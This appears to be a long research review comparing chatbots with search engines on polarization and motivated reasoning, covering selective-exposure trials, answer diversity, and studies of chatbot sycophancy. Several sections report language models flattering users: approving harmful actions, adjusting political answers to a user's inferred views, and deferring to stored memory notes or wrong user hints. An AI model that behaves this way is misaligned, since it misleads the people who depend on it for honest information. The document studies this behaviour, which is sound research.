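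In their own experiment, however, some people's views hardened. They recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side, though participants did not know this when they agreed. Republicans who got the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which was not statistically significant.

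Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with compliance, reaching 0.60 points among those who answered every question about the messages correctly. This growth is largely a product of the method, so it is weak evidence that paying more attention made the backfire worse. The calculation takes the effect of the offer on all Republicans who received it, 0.12 points, and attributes all of it to those who complied. Only 53 of the 316 complied fully, and 0.12 divided by 53/316 is about 0.7, close to the published figure, so 0.12 is the safer estimate. The estimates for Democrats grow in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14, and are never significant.

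Bail and colleagues could not determine why the Republicans' views hardened. The messages came from prominent political figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and participants also saw more political content overall that month. The tone of political Twitter may have mattered more than the disagreement itself, as in the GPT-3 experiment, where only vitriolic arguments polarized people. Less combative material seems to have the opposite effect. In three survey experiments by Peterson and Kagalwala, partisans became less hostile to outlets they associated with the other party after seeing nonpolitical or neutral political stories from those outlets.

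Research on factual evidence has mostly counted against backfire. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, for instance, both sides moved toward the evidence they received. But if people do update on evidence, it matters more which evidence reaches them, and choosing their own news can still divide them. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power each read a report from their own side and move 3 points toward it. D, the polarization measure introduced earlier, is then 6, although neither has resisted any evidence. If both had moved 3 points toward the same report, D would be zero.

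### Two expectations for chatbots

If people treat chatbots as they have treated news, many will prefer one that agrees with them, especially on politics and values. Hart and colleagues' odds of roughly two to one are a reasonable first guess at the strength of that preference. The preference may weaken or reverse when someone needs the opposing case, for instance to prepare for a negotiation or an exam. It is also easier to satisfy with a chatbot than with a newspaper, because the user can ask again instead of looking for a source that agrees with them.

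The effect on political attitudes will often be small, and many experiments will have too few people to detect it. A simple two-group comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level. Detecting the 0.06 that Levy found among subscribers would take about 4,400 people per group, or fewer if researchers measure attitudes beforehand. A study with a few hundred people that finds no difference between a chatbot and a search engine could therefore have missed an effect as large as any Levy found. Larger effects are more likely where people start out knowing little, as in the searches about caffeine, or where a chatbot replaces someone's main source of news for weeks, as CNN did for the Fox viewers.

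## What happens when people are randomly given a chatbot or a search engine?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran the first direct test of whether people look for information in a more biased way with a chatbot. They asked 115 Americans for their view on one of three policies: universal health care, student loan forgiveness, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. The six-point scale had no neutral option, so everyone had to take a side. They then randomly assigned 40 people to a search page, 38 to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 37 to the same chatbot with links to its sources. Participants entered at least three queries and wrote a short essay on the policy. Afterwards they gave their view again and rated two new articles, one from each side.

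On each topic, all three tools used the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. The search page listed each document's title and first 200 characters. The chatbot retrieved passages and wrote an answer from them, and was instructed to stay neutral. Its only information about the user's opinion came from what the user typed. Participants rated all three tools as roughly unbiased.

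Sharma and colleagues sorted the 391 queries and the sentences in the essays by whether they favoured the participant's own view, the opposite view or neither. In the table, a positive figure means a tilt toward the participant's own view.

| Outcome | Search page | Chatbot | Chatbot with links | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming minus opposing queries (percentage points) | 1.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 0.01 |
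| Attitude change toward own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| Confirming minus opposing sentences in essay (percentage points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 0.998 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
| Extra trust in the article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Extra extremeness seen in the opposing article (five-point scale) | 0.53 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.21 |

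Chatbot users asked more questions that favoured their own side than search engine users did. The gap was about 14 percentage points, but people entered only three or four queries each, so this is roughly half an extra confirming query per person. Most queries to the chatbot took no side, while about 20% leaned toward the user's view and 5% leaned against it.

Sharma and colleagues noticed that people wrote longer and more expressive questions to the chatbot. One participant opened with "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy" and went on to ask whether that was the real issue. People may also volunteer opinions to a chatbot as they would in ordinary conversation. But length alone could produce part of the gap. The query "sanctuary cities funding" is neutral whatever the person typing it thinks, while a full sentence reveals more about their views. People's questions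 to a chatbot may therefore show leanings that their search queries don't, even if the chatbot hasn't made anyone more biased.

The search page may have encouraged short queries too. It matched words by how they sound, a fairly crude method, while the chatbot matched passages by meaning. People who typed a full sentence may have got poor results and gone back to keywords, which would make their queries look more neutral than they would be on Google. Because the methods differed, the same query could also bring up different documents in the two tools, even though both searched the same collection.

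More slanted questions did not lead to more slanted essays or to a measurable change in attitude. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot gave fairly balanced information even when people asked one-sided questions, which is plausible given its instructions. But the groups were small, so the attitude result is imprecise. The averages and their spread are consistent with the chatbot without links moving people toward their own side by anywhere from 0.28 points less than search did to 0.38 points more. The upper figure is about half a standard deviation, many times larger than the effects Levy found when he changed the news people saw on Facebook.

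### Why did chatbot users rate the articles so differently?

The article ratings are the strongest evidence in the study that chat amplifies bias. Participants agreed more with the article that supported their views than with the one that opposed them, and this gap was about one point wider after chat than after search. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations for the plain chatbot and 0.78 for the one with links. The result is unlikely to be due to chance even though the study tested six outcomes, because its p-value is below 0.0083, the threshold under a strict correction for six tests. The p-value for the query result is just above that threshold.

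However, participants rated the articles only after using the tools. The two groups can still be compared because they were randomly assigned, but the ratings don't show whether chat made people more partisan readers or search made them less so.

The second possibility is that reading whole opposing articles makes the next one easier to accept, and that chatbot users missed this benefit of search. Search users opened an average of 4.5 agreeing articles and 3.3 opposing ones, so they had already read, or at least seen, several articles from the other side before the test articles. Chatbot users read summaries, and those who had links opened fewer than one per session. If this explanation is right, chat would still come out worse than search, but it would not have made people more entrenched than they were before they started.

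People favored reading material that agreed with them about equally with both tools. Leaving neutral material aside, 58% of the search group's clicks went to articles on their own side. Users of the two chatbots spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that did not, so agreeing answers took up 60% of the time. These figures are close to those from the Delft experiment, where 60% of clicks on balanced pages went to agreeing results. The comparison between the tools is inexact because one figure counts clicks and the other measures time, and because the chatbot users had asked for more agreeing material in the first place. Still, the figures give little reason to think that people read a chatbot's answers much more selectively than a page of links.

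### A chatbot that takes a side

For a second study, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave them a chatbot that favoured either their own view or the opposite one. They removed one side's documents from the collection and changed the chatbot's instructions to match. They reused the 75 chatbot users from the first study as a neutral comparison.

When the chatbot favoured the user's side, the excess of confirming queries rose to 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral chatbot and 12 for the opposing one. Users' essays also leaned further toward their own side, by 52 points compared with 35 with the neutral chatbot. Their attitudes moved 0.27 points in the direction they already leaned, while attitudes with the neutral chatbot did not change on average. This difference in attitude change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

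Since the neutral group came from the earlier study, only the comparison between the two slanted chatbots was randomized. It shows the same pattern for queries, essays and agreement with the articles, and all three differences were clearly significant. For attitudes, the figures were 0.27 and 0.08, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in groups of about 75.

People apparently followed up the points they liked from the chatbot and ignored the ones they did not. One participant, for example, replied "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. If the extra confirming questions were only follow-ups to whatever the chatbot had just raised, people with an opposing chatbot should have asked more questions favouring the other side, and their score should have fallen below zero. It stayed at 12. This selectivity is much closer to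 motivated reasoning than the difference between chat and search in the first study.

People who used the opposing chatbot wrote essays that tilted toward their own side by only 16 points, about half as much as with the neutral chatbot, although this difference was borderline statistically significant. But their agreement with the two test articles hardly changed. It seems that people can include the other side's arguments in an essay without finding them any more convincing.

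Participants noticed the slant more readily when it went against them. On a scale where 3 means neutral, they rated the opposing chatbot 2.64 and the neutral one 3.05, a significant difference. They rated the chatbot that favoured their side 3.28, not significantly different from the neutral one. Users whose chatbot selects evidence for their own side may therefore have no reason to look elsewhere. But the slant in this experiment was strong, because the chatbot could not retrieve any documents that argued for the other side.

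### A larger trial with newer tools

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tested tools more like the ones people use now. Their search page returned results from Brave, a commercial search engine, and their chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They randomly assigned 194 people to one of the tools and to one of four claims: that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should become vegetarian, or that students should have to wear school uniforms. Before and after using the tool, participants listed arguments for and against the claim and rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

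About two-thirds of each group kept exactly the same attitude. Attitudes strengthened in 16 chatbot users (16.3%) and 17 search users (17.7%), and weakened or switched sides in 17 chatbot users (17.3%) and 14 search users (14.6%). These are very small numbers of people. Both groups were about equally certain of their opinions afterwards, at 4.37 out of 5 with the chatbot and 4.36 with search.

A sample of this size could miss a sizable difference between the tools. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of people whose attitudes strengthened runs from about 12 percentage points lower with the chatbot to about 9 points higher. So the data are compatible with the chatbot strengthening the attitudes of more than a quarter of its users, compared with 18% for search. The estimate for certainty is more precise, and rules out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations.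 But Yu and Karatoprak Ersen asked about certainty only at the end, and the averages were so near the top of the scale that neither tool could have raised them much.

The team designed the trial around two measures of learning: how many new arguments people could list and how well they reasoned about their position. They calculated that they needed 202 people to detect a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, on these measures. They treated attitude change and certainty as exploratory and report no formal test of either. They did not measure how slanted people's questions were or how people judged opposing articles, so the trial has no bearing on the two differences that Sharma and colleagues found. Both teams measured attitudes, and neither found a difference between chat and search.

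The topics may also have mattered. People have argued about school uniforms for decades, and few see their views on bottled water as part of their identity. About 70% of the participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, most in South Africa, whereas Sharma and colleagues asked Americans about issues that divide their political parties. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen did see signs that strong opinions hinder learning. With either tool, people who began with strong attitudes reasoned less well about the topic and produced fewer new arguments than people with weak attitudes or none.

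### One-sided questions put to ChatGPT and Bing

Participants in both trials wrote their own questions, so the information they got depended partly on what they asked. Leung and Urminsky removed that influence by choosing the questions themselves. They reused pairs of opposite queries from their Google experiments, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", on the four topics that had not gone out of date. Each of the 774 participants saw ChatGPT-3.5's answer to one of these queries.

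| Topic | Gap in beliefs after opposite Google searches (Cohen's d) | Gap in beliefs after opposite ChatGPT answers (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 1.08 | 0.1 as printed |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The caffeine figure for ChatGPT can't be right. The paper reports p < 0.001 for all four topics. The 774 participants were spread over eight groups, or about 97 in each, and for two groups of that size the test statistic is:

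t ≈ d × √(n / 2) = 0.1 × √48.5 ≈ 0.7

A t value of 0.7 gives a p-value of about 0.5, far above 0.001. For a p-value below 0.001, d would have to be at least 0.48. The printed figure may have a missing digit or a misplaced decimal point, but either way it is not evidence that ChatGPT neutralized the question about caffeine.

On the other three topics, ChatGPT's answers had about the same effect as Google's results for gas prices, a larger effect for crime and a much smaller one for nuclear energy. The difference for crime could easily be due to chance. The difference for nuclear energy is too large for that, but it may not be due to the tool alone, because Leung and Urminsky ran the Google and ChatGPT experiments separately, with different participants. People in the Google experiments also ran the search themselves, whereas those in the ChatGPT study read a single ready-made answer and could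 not reply to it, so the study doesn't test conversation. It shows how one-sided ChatGPT's answers were in 2023, with a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

All these effects appeared even though ChatGPT's replies mentioned the opposing view. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes the typical reply as about three detailed paragraphs on what the user asked, followed by a brief "however". He thinks people respond to the relative weight of the evidence, so a caveat at the end does little. This would also explain why slanted questions to Sharma's neutral chatbot didn't slant the essays, since it was instructed to answer neutrally throughout.

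Leung and Urminsky repeated the caffeine experiment with 296 people and Microsoft's Bing, which by then used GPT-4 to help with searches, and again found that opposite queries led to different beliefs. Bing sometimes rewrote people's queries, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" and "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". Urminsky said in the Chicago Booth Review interview that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. The paper reports a Bing experiment only for caffeine, so that claim has less evidence behind it than the rest. If it is correct, how a tool handles a slanted question matters more than whether it answers in links or in prose.

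### How varied are the answers?

A single chatbot answer may cover a narrower range of claims than a page of links to several authors' work. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of claims made by 27 language models on 155 topics, from democracy and nuclear weapons to historical figures in 12 countries. They asked each model about each topic in 200 different ways, such as by requesting an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. They then used other language models to split the responses into about 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

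Their score, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, depends on the share p of all claims that falls into each group:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If a model makes 100 different claims equally often, it scores 100. If it makes one of them half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 99, it scores about 20, because most of what people read is repetition.

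Every model scored lower on diversity than Google. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the search results averaged 3,110, about 18.7% higher. Wright and colleagues consider this gap a minimum, because their method understates the variety of the search results. Newer models in most families scored higher than older ones, so the gap has been shrinking. Letting a model retrieve web pages before it answered also raised its score substantially, so conversational search should fall between a chatbot without web access and a list of links. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of the standard account of a topic. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) likewise found that leading models often return the same few standard answers when many others are valid.

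Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, reached a similar result with questions from real users. They analysed 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 and classed only 21% of users' prompts as something a search engine could plausibly answer. Much of the rest was writing, editing, role-play or making images. For the searchable questions, they compared how varied in meaning ChatGPT's answers and the top Google results were. Google's results were slightly more varied on most topics (1.052 against 1.027), but ChatGPT's answers were more varied on creative topics.

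But varied information can still be one-sided. Forty pages can make thousands of different claims that all favour one side, and a short answer can include the best argument for each. Less variety could even reduce polarization if a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power ask a chatbot about reactor safety and get much the same account. With a page of links, each can click on an article they expect to agree with. Polarization is more likely if the chatbot's answers are narrow and tailored to each person's question, because the two people get different accounts and neither sees the other's. Wright and colleagues used requests that did not favour a side, so their scores don't measure how often this happens.

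Narrow answers may also lead to narrower questions. Yu and colleagues found that users' questions were 4.6% less varied by the seventieth turn of a conversation than at the start, often because people followed up on something ChatGPT had written. An answer one standard deviation more varied tended to be followed by a question only 0.5% more varied. Few people type 70 messages in one conversation, and those who do may be pursuing a single task. This evidence is observational and concerns focus, and people who focus on a topic are not necessarily looking for one side of it.

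### Do people learn less from a chatbot?

People might also learn less from a chatbot, even if its answer is balanced. Melumad and Yun tested this in online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summaries or web search, then wrote advice on it for someone else. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that those who used a language model felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. Other people were also less likely to adopt it, according to Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's summary of the work.

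In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) attributes the appeal of chatbots to how effortless learning feels when people can ask a question, get a polished synthesis and move on. With links, they have to open pages, compare them and draw conclusions from them, and that work seems to deepen their knowledge.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen expected the same result but did not find it. After the task, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58, and the quality of their reasoning was about the same. Chatbot users also spent longer with the tool, averaging 479 seconds compared with 329 for search users, though they may have spent some of that time reading long replies. The results can be reconciled, because chatbot users can list as many arguments as search users and still care less about them or write blander advice.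 A trial of 194 people also can't detect some differences that an experimental programme with more than 10,000 can.

Shallower learning could weaken motivated reasoning or strengthen it. A person who remembers few details has less material for the kind of justification Kunda describes, and might give up a new opinion more easily. But they may also know too little about the opposing case to see how strong it is. Melumad and Yun measured the quality of people's advice, which doesn't settle any of this.

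### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the seeming conflict between these studies arises because they measured different outcomes. Chat looks worse than search in studies of what people ask, how they judge new articles and how deeply they learn. It looks about the same in the two studies that measured people's attitudes before and after they used it. More slanted questions could still leave attitudes unchanged if the extra slant is too small to matter in a single session, and a rough calculation suggests that it is.

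In Sharma's first study, chat raised the excess of confirming queries by about 14 percentage points. In Leung and Urminsky's ChatGPT study, opposite queries left people about 0.5 standard deviations apart, so a one-sided query would move someone about 0.25 standard deviations from where a balanced query would have left them. If the effects simply add up, the extra confirming queries should shift the average chatbot user toward their own side by:

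0.14 × 0.25 ≈ 0.035 standard deviations

Detecting a shift that small takes about 13,000 people per group, by the rule of thumb 16/d². Sharma and colleagues had about 40 per group, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen just under 100. Even if a chatbot responded to slanted questions as strongly as Google did on nuclear energy, the shift (d) would be about 0.1, and detecting it would still take about 1,600 people per group. The calculation assumes that each query counts equally and that a conversation works like a single answer, so it gives only an order of magnitude. But neither trial was large enough to detect the effect on attitudes that the other results predict.

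The same calculation gives some reason to doubt the article ratings. A difference of 0.63 to 0.78 standard deviations is about 20 times what extra confirming queries would probably produce, especially with a chatbot that answered neutrally. Either something else about chat caused the difference, such as people not reading whole articles by the other side, or the true effect is smaller. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because with 40 people per group only a large difference reaches significance. Nobody in the later trial rated opposing articles, so this finding still rests on 115 people and a chatbot from 2023.

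The remaining differences are in the tools and the tasks. Sharma's study had a neutral instruction that protected participants from the slant in their own questions, while the study of ChatGPT-3.5's answers about gas prices had no similar safeguard. Brave's search results are a tougher comparison for a chatbot than those from a page that matches words by their sound. In both trials that let people converse freely, participants used a custom-built chatbot for one session on a topic the researchers chose, and the chatbot had no earlier conversations with them to draw on.

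## How far do chatbots fit their answers to what the user believes?

Unlike the custom-built chatbots in those trials, many commercial chatbots store notes about each user between conversations. Companies also train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Both practices could tilt answers toward what the user already believes, even when the question is neutral.

### How training can reward agreement

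*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how developers train chatbots. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It then trains the model on questions paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of following it with another. Next, the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model.

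Agreement gets in through the rankings. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the reward model scores them higher and the chatbot learns to give them, although nobody may have intended it. In the usual version of the method, the difference between two answers' scores, r, determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, a reward model fitted to their choices will score that answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.20 / β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise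 by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give the agreeable one 88% of the time. Real training is messier than this calculation, and developers also reward accuracy.

Ordinary users seem to share the raters' preference. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that did not, and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trains on users' ratings, or wants users to come back, therefore has a reason to leave some sycophancy in.

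A search engine can choose and order existing pages based on the query or past clicks, but it can't rewrite them to suit the reader. A chatbot can respond to anything the user says in the conversation, including that they are worried about a planned reactor, and it has many more ways to agree with the user.

### How often do chatbots side with the user?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, on questions about people's own conduct. They used another language model to judge whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

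The "49% more often" figure is a gap in percentage points. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 3,000 requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39.1% of their explicit verdicts, while the models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of about 48 points. If the 49% were a relative increase, they would have approved only about 58% of the time.

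These percentages leave out replies without an explicit verdict, which were the majority for both people and models. Across all replies, people explicitly approved in about 12% of cases and the models in about 25%. People explicitly disapproved in 19%, and the models in only about 3%. The models approved about twice as often as people did, but differed more in how rarely they told users they were wrong. The human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's would be.

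A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the readers had blamed, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A model that answered at random would do so about half the time, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. Testing posts whose writers were in the right would help, because a flattering model would side with nearly all of those writers and a random one with only half. The advice questions are stronger evidence, since the models' verdicts on them went heavily in one direction.

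The models differed most on a third set, of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. On average, they approved of the action in 47% of their explicit verdicts, but the rate ranged from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. This range suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since released newer models.

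Wanting to have been in the right is a clear example of a directional goal, so these results are relevant to motivated reasoning even though they concern quarrels and white lies. But the study compared chatbots with human advisers. It did not test whether a person who typed the same quarrel into a search engine would have found a sympathetic page or a critical one.

### Do chatbots adjust their politics?

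*AI Pandering* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Other language models played users with various political views, who held conversations of several turns without stating their ideology. In 60 to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved toward endorsing the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative personas, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims.

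The different news sources are the closest parallel to the filter bubble that people feared Google would create. Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of one in Google's results, but the chatbots apparently did produce something like it. However, the personas had revealed their leanings over several messages, and people reveal much less in a typical search query. A fair comparison would also put the personas' own words into a search engine.

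With simulated users, researchers can run many conversations that differ only in the user's politics, but a language model told to play a conservative may express conservative views more plainly and consistently than a real conservative would. *AI Pandering* found the strongest effects with extreme and confrontational personas, so the range of 60 to 90% may be too high for people with milder views. That range is also the share of conversations that moved toward the user and doesn't measure how far they moved.

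Timoneda found that the answer depends heavily on the system and the topic. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a fictional user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them were capable of accommodating people. On abortion they behaved very differently:

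| System | Response to the user's politics on abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took a position and matched it to every user's politics |
| Google's Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their view |
| xAI's Grok | Accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

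On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position whoever was asking, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Yet *AI Pandering* found pandering over vaccine safety, another subject with strong scientific evidence. The measures may explain part of the difference. Timoneda scored the position a system took, while *AI Pandering* also counted validation and expressed confidence. A chatbot can tell a sceptical user that vaccines are safe while sounding less sure than it would with somebody else.

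Grok also applied its guesses about users to new subjects. After a conversation about abortion, it adjusted its answer on gun control to fit users who had not mentioned guns. A search about abortion followed by one for "gun control" would not normally give a search engine as much information about the user. Systems also change between versions. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while the later Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

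Arguing with a chatbot seems to make it more agreeable. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question. This matters for motivated reasoning because people who dislike the first answer are the most likely to keep arguing, and sometimes the chatbot will give way.

### What memory and stored profiles add

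A chatbot can draw on earlier conversations in two main ways. The company's software can place the old messages before the new question, or have a model condense them into short notes and supply those instead. Suppose the notes record that a user opposes nuclear power, and months later she asks what electricity from different sources costs. If the note changes which costs the chatbot mentions, *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, meaning that stored beliefs influence an answer that should not depend on them.

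Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the person asking. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

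| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are again percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign, so Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75% with a memory profile. But the researchers also told the models to personalize their answers when they supplied the profiles, and they suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than anything in the profiles. Some of the effect of chat history also had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini,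 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

On political topics, two chatbots fit their answers more closely to users' views when they had inferred the users' politics very accurately. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Chat history alone had no significant effect on the ratings. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. Claude's description of the students' politics was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of them, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

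Chatbots will probably get better at guessing what users believe as companies give them more information about those users. Google's Gemini can already draw on a user's whole web search history, according to Jain and colleagues, and could use it to tailor its explanation of a tax policy.

The notes themselves may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after a simulated user had expressed a misconception in earlier chats. Models with a memory system repeated or deferred to the misconception more than models given the old chats, and much of the increase came from extracting the notes, possibly because a note records what the user believes but leaves out the correction that followed.

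A chatbot's memory of a user can affect its answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Its answers without a profile were most like those it gave to left-leaning users, so a profile probably changes the answers more for right-leaning users. Switching memory off would also remove its benefits, such as remembering a user's allergy when suggesting recipes. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system can determine when to ignore a stored memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

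### When the chatbot does the searching

With a search engine, the user chooses the query and decides which results to open, but in conversational search the model does both. A chatbot could therefore correct for a one-sided question by searching more even-handedly than the user would. If it adopted the user's assumption instead, its search would also be one-sided, and the user would not see it happen.

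Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this in small fictional worlds so that models could not answer from memory. In one world, the models were asked who wrote a set of tables. Three documents supported the correct author, three supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant. The documents supporting the correct author were better evidence because they were firsthand records from the time. Each model could search or open a document eight times in total. In one version, the user added that they believed the wrong author had written the tables but were not sure, and asked the model to check.

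For six of the nine models with usable results, this hint reduced the share of correct answers by up to 43.5 percentage points. Xiao and Yu traced where in the search each model went wrong. They also tried two extra instructions on some of the models: to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, or to read at least one source supporting each candidate answer.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong hint (points) | Where the error mainly arose | Change when told to seek opposing evidence (points) | Change when told to read both sides (points) |
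|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Finding documents | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Finding documents | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opening documents | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | After reading | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | After reading | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | After reading | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | – | −1.0 | −2.0 |
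| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | – | Not tested | Not tested |

When given a hint naming the wrong author, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the evidence it needed. The wrong author's name appeared in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% without the hint. The share of trials in which the search results included any document supporting the right author fell from 76% to about 21%. Leung and Urminsky found the same narrow search effect in people, but here the model wrote the one-sided queries for the user. Because the search tool matched words, the result doesn't show whether Luna was looking for confirmation or just repeating the name in the hint.

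Models, like people, can read opposing evidence without answering any better. When given a hint, MiniMax found the opposing documents about as often as it did without one and opened them only slightly less often. Yet even after opening one, it gave the planted answer in 45% of cases, compared with 23% without the hint. Telling it to look for opposing evidence made it open more such documents but answer less accurately. GLM-5 also went wrong after reading them, but the same instruction raised its accuracy by 30 points, more than the hint had lowered it.

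Correct hints improved accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so it is reasonable for a model to take the user's suggestion seriously when users are often right. Xiao and Yu caution that the harm from wrong hints could reflect trust in the user as well as sycophancy or confirmation bias. The documents were also very short, with a median of 17 to 18 words, and a model searching the real web can find far more material. Still, three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy from wrong hints, which suggests that conversational search does not have to repeat the user's mistake.

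A slanted search ranking can also influence a chatbot's answer, even if the user never sees the list. In a separate test without hints, Xiao and Yu changed only whether the document supporting the right answer or the one supporting the wrong answer came first on the results page. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models give that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the researchers supplied all the evidence at once, most of the models showed no such effect.

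### Does a friendly tone stop people from checking?

Users can still catch a slanted answer by checking other sources, but a warm, human-like chatbot may make them less inclined to do so. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), a survey of 173 Americans, found that people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT more than people who used only Google daily did (4.3 against 3.5 on a five-point scale). They also saw it as more human-like and were more willing to prefer it for that quality despite a risk of wrong information. A survey can't show whether the human-likeness produced the trust, or whether people who trusted ChatGPT used it more and came to see it as human-like.

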